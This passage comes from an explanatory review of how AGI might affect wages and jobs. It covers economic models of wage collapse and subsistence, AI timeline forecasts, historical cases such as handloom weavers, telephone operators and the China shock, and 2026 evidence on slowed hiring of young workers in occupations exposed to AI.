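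Restrepo's economy before AGI has people but no capital, so the workers in his proof can leave the AGI economy without needing anything from it. Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each and therefore earn 1.40. Without machines they would produce 0.50 each, exactly the wage they receive after the collapse. To work in the old way, they would have to rent machines at about three times the old price, because every machine can now do a worker's job. Restrepo's lower limit on wages therefore also holds in Korinek and Suh's model, but there it is only the 0.50 that a worker can produce without machines.

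The figure of 0.50 isn't a forecast either. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle "misguided". Data on today's economy can't show what a worker would be worth once capital and labor became interchangeable, and different ways of extrapolating from today's economy to that point give arbitrarily different wages. According to Trammell, Korinek agreed in discussion that there was no particular reason to choose the one used in the paper.

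Trammell's own example makes the cost of a robot decisive. Robots do the same work as people, and both need equipment. Introducing them is like increasing the population, which doesn't lower wages if everyone ends up with as much equipment as before. If a third of income goes to equipment, investors do best by giving each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot. With no other change in technology, the results are as follows:

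| Price of a robot, compared with today's equipment per worker | Equipment per worker afterward | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 8 times today's | Doubles |
| 2 times | Same as today | Unchanged |
| One quarter | One eighth of today's | Halves |

Cheap robots are bad for wages because investors would rather buy another robot than better tools for the workers they have.

Wages can fall much further if some production needs no workers. In another of Trammell's examples, investors divide their capital between fully robotic production and tools for people. If robotic production improves much faster, they move nearly all their capital into it, and wages fall toward zero, even though nothing in the economy is in fixed supply. If technology that helps workers improves just as quickly, wages rise.

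### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A subsistence wage is the lowest wage a person can live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labor. AI workers are software, so their number can grow as fast as the supply of chips, which doubles every few years. Doubling the American railroad network would take much longer. If factories, roads and railroads can't keep up, each worker has less to work with and adds less to output. Barnett doesn't conclude that wages must fall, because AGI could also speed up construction and research. He finds it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years.

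His long-run argument is about things that investment can't produce, mainly land and energy. Better technology can make up for their scarcity, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress runs out, additional AI workers push wages down, as additional people did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages couldn't stay below subsistence then because people starved and labor became scarcer. AI workers need electricity instead of food, and if they cost less to run than a person costs to feed, nothing stops wages from falling below subsistence and staying there.

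Comparative advantage, the usual reply, can leave people with work but doesn't stop their wages from falling. In Albrecht's example, people do the care work, but AI could do ten hours of it in one hour, so nobody has a reason to pay a human carer more than a tenth of the price of an hour of AI. The carer can earn up to $20 an hour if an hour of AI costs $200, but only up to 20 cents if it costs $2, despite having a comparative advantage in both cases. Korinek (2024) makes a similar point about horses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. The combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value, although they have never lost their comparative advantage over people.

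Whether people can live on wages then depends on what an hour of AI costs compared with the things they need. In Restrepo's model, compute never becomes worthless, because the economy can always put more of it to use and nothing else is scarce. But suppose the amount of land is fixed and landowners receive 10 percent of income. If the number of workers (nearly all of them AI) and the amount of equipment both grow a millionfold, the wage falls by 75 percent under the standard production function Barnett uses. A fourfold rise in general productivity would restore the wage, but an hour's pay would still buy only a millionth as much land as before, because productivity growth raises rents as much as wages. Unless farming comes to need far less land, people living on wages could be unable to afford food even if their pay looks adequate when measured in manufactured goods.

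A millionfold increase is extreme, and land and minerals don't limit the economy much today. Mining is only 1.2 percent of American GDP. Trammell therefore thinks the pressure from scarce natural resources is weak in conditions like today's. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Farmers have also long been getting more food from each acre.

These are good reasons to expect the shortage to come late. They don't refute Barnett's long-run argument, but that argument can't support his one-in-three chance within 20 years, because he believes technology is still far from its limits. That forecast must rest mostly on AI workers multiplying faster than people can build everything else, a problem he thinks technological progress may well solve. He offers both probabilities as guesses and doesn't derive them from a model.

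People wouldn't necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. Barnett is broadly optimistic that they could live on investments, welfare or charity. Restrepo shows that even if land is scarce, AGI can't reduce the total of wages and land rents. This would protect workers who owned a fair share of the land, but not those who rented.

### Would people still pay for human-made services?

Some services are worth more because a person provides them, and Korinek suggests people might keep such work after AGI. Customers may want authentic human connection from a therapist or a child carer, sports fans want to watch people, and many religions require human clergy. Korinek expects these preferences to last longer than laws that require a human doctor or distrust of machines, but thinks AI may gradually erode them as well.

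Trammell makes a good case that this demand could protect labor, and then argues against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a person whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human-made services, L:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This person cares little about human-made services, which can provide at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with up to 10 from machine-made goods. But each person can work only so many hours, so L stays at about 1 per person while K can grow without limit. Prices reflect the satisfaction a buyer gets from one more unit, which for human-made services is always 0.37.

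| Machine-made goods per person | Satisfaction from one more | Share of spending that goes to human-made services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

Machine-made goods could become so plentiful that hardly anyone would pay for more of them, and nearly all income would go to singers, athletes and other people whose work machines can't replace. Most economic models exclude this possibility because they treat everything people buy as a single good.

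Trammell gives several reasons to think it won't happen. Labor wouldn't be the only scarce thing, so rich people could spend their money on natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products instead. They could also spend it on contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war, where success depends on having more than the other side. And some people might never run out of uses for machines, such as a philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible.

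Human-made services also take up the customer's time. A concert by human musicians takes an evening, and if machines offered a much better way to spend it, many people wouldn't go even with a free ticket. The same applies to a meal cooked by a human chef, because eating it means not eating a machine-made dinner that night.

Trammell's most persuasive reply is that people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on songs, because they invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because competitors kept introducing other drinks, even though the company can make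 as much of it as it likes. Advanced AI would be very good at inventing new goods.

Trammell also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that in recent decades richer Americans have spent a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The labor share still fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. This supports Trammell's conclusion, but machines couldn't do most work in that period, so we can't infer much from it about how much people would pay for something just because a human did it. People still pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play much better.

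Protecting the labor share might not protect most workers, because a few famous performers could receive nearly all the pay. But Trammell thinks pay could rise even if the labor share were tiny, as in Restrepo's model.

Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate this for the scenario in which AGI arrives in 20 years. From year 14, the government holds back automation just enough to make wages grow as fast as possible, and they keep growing instead of collapsing. This lowers output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

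### How soon machines could do all work

In November 2026, forecast timelines for powerful AI became much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

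The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of a report by the evaluation organization METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. The project's simpler extrapolations now place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters published quickly and describe their analysis of why the old model failed as highly preliminary.

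The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have moved in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would still be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

AI researchers as a group have given far later dates, with a median for the full automation of labor of soon after 2100 in a survey published in 2025, which Trammell cites. Recent experience is a reason to doubt these dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and the general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics were further off. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as progress they expected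 in six months typically took six to 18 months.

AGI would have to do physical work such as plumbing, nursing and building as well as white-collar work. Korinek wrote in 2024 that robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away, although AGI might help to design them. If AI masters office work in 2027 and these robots arrive much later, the scenario with a bout of automation is a better guide to the years in between than the scenarios with full AGI.

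Companies also take time to adopt new AI capabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* presents the view that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The economist Noah Smith, whose comparative-advantage argument Korinek was answering, complains that people in the technology industry treat mass displacement as an article of faith. His *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026) points instead to how well human labor has held up so far. That evidence comes from a period when AI still needs people for much of the work, and such AI can raise wages even in Korinek and Suh's model.

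## What earlier technological changes did to workers

Machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries, and workers in the countries that industrialized first now earn many times what their ancestors did. Optimists about AI rely heavily on this record. But some workers lost most of their pay and never got it back, and British workers in general may have gained very little in the first decades of industrialization.

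### The handloom weavers

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how hand spinners lost their work while cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, an example of the productivity effect in the task model. Many former spinners took up weaving, which they could learn to do at home fairly easily. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

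Then the power loom mechanized weaving too. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Consumer prices moved far less, so real pay more than halved by 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

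Most handloom weavers kept working. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level into the early 1830s. Some couldn't bear factory discipline, but there were also few other jobs. Spinning was already mechanized, and weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who cost less. The number of handloom weavers had fallen to 43,000 by 1850, according to Crafts (2020) in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, and the trade eventually disappeared.

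By 1820, handloom weavers had already lost more than half their pay, although Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. In the first decade of the century, power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Crowding into a trade that almost anybody could enter probably caused much of this early fall in pay, and better power looms then prevented a recovery. If so, when displaced workers move into an occupation, its pay can collapse well before machines do most of its work.

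The economist David Ricardo, then a member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labor at all. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that what happened to the weavers changed his mind, since he had heard the theoretical argument for his new view in 1817 and rejected it.

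### Did British workers as a whole fall behind?

Weavers were a small part of the workforce, but the economic historian Robert Allen thinks it was a long time before workers elsewhere gained what the weavers lost. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the early period after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the English working class in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

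People who write about AI often quote Allen's figures of 46 percent growth in output per worker and 12 percent growth in real wages, but neither has held up well. Crafts repeated the calculation and found that Allen's method gives 39 percent for output per worker. The 12 percent comes from the historian Charles Feinstein's wage index. With the price index that Allen prefers, real wages rose by 18 percent. The gap is still large, but on these figures wages grew about half as fast as output per worker, not a quarter as fast.

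Estimates of how much real wages rose depend on what workers bought and how many days they worked, and historians disagree about both. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of living in cities, and estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

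Gregory Clark is the best-known optimist. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) uses building workers' wages to trace living standards over eight centuries. In related work, Clark built a new price index, which implied that workers' incomes grew faster than output per person. Allen compared Clark's index with Feinstein's and judged that Clark had improved some components but made many others worse. An index combining the best parts of both was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also found that real wages paused even with Clark's prices, though the pause was less marked.

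Historians usually estimate a laborer's annual income by multiplying his day wage by an assumed 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added an estimate of what their food and lodging were worth. They found that annual incomes rose much more than day wages did. If day laborers earned about as much over a year as men on annual contracts, they would have needed to work fewer than 150 days a year in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The annual incomes make workers look richer than day wages do, but much of the extra income came from working longer.

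| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen first gave it | 46 |
| Output per worker, as corrected by Crafts | 39 |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wage, Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18 |
| Real income, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5 |

Only Clark's series removes the lag in pay altogether. Even so, a lag in what wages could buy doesn't prove that employers took a larger share of income. Suppose a worker earns 10 shillings a week, the price of a shirt falls from 2 shillings to 1, and the price of bread stays the same. The worker can't buy any more bread, but an employer who sells shirts now has to sell 10 of them to cover the wage instead of 5. Something like this happened in Britain, where manufactured goods became cheaper and workers spent most of their money on other things.

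Crafts therefore measures wages against the price of everything the economy produced. By that measure, the labor share was 61 percent in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860, with a dip around 1800. Allen estimated that it fell from about 56 percent to 44 percent over roughly the same period, which does not fit the other estimates Crafts collects. Crafts describes a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich, in which profits rose from 17 to 31 percent of income at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 percent to under 9 percent.

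He also thinks the wage stagnation looks less damning in context. Output per worker grew by only about 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, so there were few gains to share. The population was growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling. If the earlier pattern had held, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but real wages rose slightly.

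Britain's economy grew slowly during this period, and most workers got a modest part of that growth, and got it late. The Industrial Revolution is therefore not a safe example of rapid automation making a country rich while its workers were no better off.

### What ended the pause

Allen's explanation relies on investment. New technology made capital more valuable, but in the early nineteenth century firms could rarely substitute machines for workers or workers for machines. Each new industrial job needed its own equipment, and each new city worker needed housing. Capital was scarce, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow with output.

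The task model has the same race between automation and investment. Population growth made it harder for investment to keep up, because each additional worker needed equipment too. When Allen removes the population boom from a simulation, the lag in wages nearly disappears. Other historians have blamed low real wages on wars, bad harvests and grain tariffs, which Allen regards as secondary. The weak point of his model is that he set it up to reproduce a fall of ten percentage points in the labor share between 1770 and 1860, when on Crafts's figures the share hardly fell.

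Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology and on who held power. Early textile machinery mostly replaced people. From the 1830s, and more widely after 1850, railways, heavy industry and American methods of manufacturing with standardized parts created new tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Workers could claim a share of the gains because trade unions won the power to bargain and more men got the vote. In their account, the technology itself did not guarantee that workers would benefit.

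Real wages began to rise steadily in the mid- or late 1830s, when most working men still couldn't vote. Political reform therefore explains the start of the recovery less well than it explains how workers kept their share later. Investment and new tasks fit the timing better, and the two explanations are compatible, since the railways that created new tasks also required investment.

### The telephone operators

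The automation of telephone switchboards allows a much cleaner test of how technology affects workers than the Industrial Revolution, for which historians have patchy records and only one country to study. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's telephone network, one city at a time, so that callers could dial for themselves.

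*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compares cities before and after they switched to dialing with similar cities that still had operators. AT&T automated mainly because manual switching had become too complicated in large markets, not because of local labor market conditions. This makes the comparison more convincing. The main sample has 2,846 cities, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

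After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment for that group. Because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a possible first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups. Yet the employment rate of young women didn't fall. Many took jobs as typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead, at similar or slightly lower wages.

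The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them to the next census, even if they had married and changed their names. Ten years later, these women were less likely to be working than similar operators in cities without dialing, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Dialing had only modest effects on the price and quality of telephone service, so the new jobs can't have come from a local boom in productivity. Instead, other employers hired young women who would otherwise have been operators. That is encouraging, because even automation that brings only modest improvements need not leave later entrants without work. But displacement seems to have outweighed the new jobs in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those hit hard by the Great Depression.

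### Industrial robots and Chinese imports

More recent American evidence is less comforting. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots in local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before robots spread. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in American industry, they used the rate at which the same industries adopted robots in Europe.

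One more robot per thousand workers, roughly what the United States added over the period studied, reduced the share of the population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is about 400,000 jobs, a small number for the US economy. These national estimates depend on a model of trade between local areas, because comparing areas can't by itself measure an effect they all share.

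Germany installed far more robots per worker, with different results. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, sometimes in new roles, but firms hired fewer young people. So automation doesn't always hurt established workers most. Whether it does depends partly on how easily firms can dismiss them and whether firms retrain them.

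Like automation, the surge in Chinese imports after 1990 removed the demand for particular kinds of work, and economists have followed its consequences for longer. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets whose industries faced more or less Chinese competition. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports.

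Few workers affected by Chinese import competition moved to other industries or places, although textbook models predict that they would. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that this competition stopped increasing around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the worst-affected places were still depressed in 2019. Government transfers rose only modestly.

*Places versus People* (2025), a follow-up with more detailed records, examines the towns and their workers separately. The number of jobs in the affected places more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs were mostly in fairly low-paid services such as health care, shops and hotels. Many went to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Former manufacturing workers took few of them and never fully made up their lost earnings, so a recovery in a town's employment does not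 show that the people who lost their jobs have recovered.

### The long fall in poverty

Living standards still rose enormously over the long run. *Inequality Among World Citizens* (François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, 2002) estimates that 84 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, 55 percent in 1950 and 24 percent in 1992. The World Bank, which uses a somewhat different measure, now puts the figure at about 10 percent. Estimates for the nineteenth century are rough, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend.

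Mass unemployment hasn't lasted either. Early industrial Britain had no mass unemployment, despite what happened to the weavers. In the United States, agriculture employed about 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and the children and grandchildren of farm workers found other work. Unemployment rose sharply in the 1930s, when many people blamed machines, but it later fell.

Machines explain only part of the fall in poverty, which also owes a lot to medicine, trade, schooling and public policy. More than half of the fall in the poverty rate came after 1950, well over a century after the power loom was invented. A handloom weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been over 60 when British wages began to rise steadily. The long record is strong evidence against the idea that automation must impoverish people, but it is a poor guide to what happens to any one generation.

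### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual counterexample. For most of the nineteenth century, machines increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long-distance transport, but they brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses pulled them the rest of the way. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark, the optimist about British wages, notes that the number of working horses in England did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million. The internal combustion engine then took over the short journeys and the plowing, and by 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which employers would have kept all the horses, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

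The number of horses rose during a century of steam power, so anyone extrapolating in 1901 would have expected it to keep rising. Similarly, on a smaller scale, mechanized spinning made the weavers prosperous until machines could weave too. In both cases, rising demand during partial automation was no guide to what would happen once machines could do the remaining work.

But people differ from horses in important ways. A horse could do little besides pull and carry, so one invention was enough to replace it. People have moved from fields to factories to offices, and some customers will pay extra for work done by a person. People can also own property and vote for transfers, though that is little help to someone with no property in a country without elections. The horse analogy shows what could happen if machines can do nearly everything people can do, but it isn't evidence that they will.

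### Whether AI will follow the pattern

Workers displaced by earlier automation survived by moving to work that machines couldn't do. Spinners became weavers, and women who might have been telephone operators became typists. Carvalho worries that AI will take over the cognitive work that people used to move into, and the case of the typists supports this most strongly, because AI already does typing and secretarial work well. Physical and personal work would remain for a while, but pay could fall if many people crowded into jobs that are easy to enter, as it did for the weavers.

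Earlier technologies also affected a narrower range of jobs. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only about 13 percent of British workers, and telephone operators later made up about 2 percent of employed American women. Other employers could therefore absorb the people affected. If AI displaces workers in many occupations at once, the whole economy could resemble the Depression-era cities where there were too few new jobs to replace the old ones.

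The earlier changes were also slow. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts finds that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Mechanical telephone switching took about as long. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that inventors developed it in the 1880s, and AT&T took nearly a century to finish replacing its operators. Those delays gave young people time to choose other occupations. If AI can do most office work within a few years, as some forecasters expect, students could train for jobs that no longer exist when they finish.

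The same delays are a reason to doubt that AI will spread so quickly. AT&T was rich, technically capable and had one well-defined task to automate, yet automating it took decades. Most firms have messier work and less expertise. AI is easier to install than a telephone exchange because it runs on computers firms already have, but reorganizing a business around it may take much longer than buying it.

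People have also wrongly predicted the end of work. In the 1920s and 1930s, many feared that the lost jobs would never return, and nobody could have predicted from the design of a telephone exchange that restaurants would hire more waitresses. So being unable to imagine the next jobs is weak evidence that there won't be any. Wages stagnated in early industrial Britain, but growth was so slow then that this doesn't show what would happen if AI made output grow several times faster. There would be far more to share, and the productivity effect would be stronger wherever people were still needed.

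Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome depends on choices about the technology. AI could give nurses, teachers and electricians better information and let them take on harder tasks, or firms could use it mainly to replace workers and monitor those who remain. So far, they see more signs of automation and monitoring. Even if new tasks appear, the American evidence on operators and factory workers suggests that young people would get most of the new jobs, while many mid-career workers would have to accept lower pay or stop working.

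## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far, and what forecasters expect

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States, the country most of the research covers. But hiring was slow, especially of young people for jobs whose tasks AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. They know less about AI's effects on pay, and almost nothing about its effects on poverty.

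### Few layoffs, slow hiring

In the four weeks to 7 November 2026, new claims for American unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of their payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4 percent. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. It is fairly comfortable for people with jobs but hard on those looking for one.

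Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. At September's pace, American employers lay off that many people every four days. The count is also a poor measure of AI's effect, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or leave AI unmentioned when it is the real reason. The count also misses jobs that companies decided not to fill, since they don't announce those decisions.

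Workers' own reports are similar. In the summer of 2026, YouGov polled 1,250 American workers. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had won a promotion related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent is only about 40 people, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether AI was the reason.

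The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks how quickly workers are shifting between occupations and compares the pace with earlier periods, such as the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread at work. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment. This method would reveal a large upheaval but could easily miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties, who are a small part of the workforce.

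*The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) says that the Federal Reserve's field report for October found AI was starting to reduce employment in five of the Fed's twelve districts. The report collects accounts from local businesses, so it can show a change before the statistics do, but it doesn't count the jobs lost.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. Software development and customer service are typical exposed occupations.

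Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

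This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI, Claude, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. It did not fall similarly where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work, although this second pattern is less clear in more recent data. The difference is their best evidence that AI itself is involved, because other factors, such as high interest rates, would probably not affect jobs according to how people use a chatbot. The age gap may exist because AI is good at the written-down knowledge that new graduates bring and worse at what people learn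 from years of practice.

Two other studies also point to slower hiring. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of younger ones. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026), however, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure, especially among the young. People in these occupations aren't losing their jobs any faster than others, but they take longer to find new ones.

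*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, Richmond Fed, 2026) finds that the chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But this group is too small to explain the national decline. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023. Even if AI caused the entire fall among more exposed workers, it would explain only about half of the total.

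The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They projected the growth in white-collar jobs from 2005 to 2019 forward to the present. On that trend, the economy would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. Irwin and Brown (2026) add in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs.

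The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their figures on job postings relate more directly to AI. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed.

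### Graduates in 2026 and workers in Denmark

If AI is closing off first jobs, new graduates should be finding it unusually hard to get work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Using the same months matters because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

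Young graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar comparison. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without a degree, even though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute therefore thinks AI is unlikely to be driving the rise.

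Using young people without degrees as a comparison group could hide an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations among jobs that don't require a degree. If AI is also taking entry-level call center and office work from people who never went to college, the two groups could both do worse while the difference between them stays the same. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates avoids this problem. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so a result that isn't statistically significant does not rule out a modest effect.

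The most detailed evidence of small effects comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who adopted chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged them, did no better or worse than others, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than about 2 percent. Because the study compares users with non-users, it doesn't depend on guesses about which occupations AI could affect. But it covers 2023 and 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks without help, and it looks at people who already had jobs, the group that every study finds least affected.

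### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. A young person who stays in education, or takes a job in a restaurant instead of an office, lowers employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The Dallas Fed concluded in January 2026 that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer moved straight from outside the workforce into a job. Most of the effect would therefore not show up in unemployment rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 19 percent shortfall and Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise in unemployment can both be correct.

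A general hiring slowdown can also look like an effect of AI on young workers. Iscenko and Millet (2026) give the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older and the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because no new 22-year-olds join. The older groups stay the same size, because people move into them from below as others move out. Hiring slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, so the youngest workers there would show the steepest decline even if firms had treated all ages alike.

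Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than this effect would predict. They also find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, who start work at similar ages in exposed and unexposed jobs. Aging is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it.

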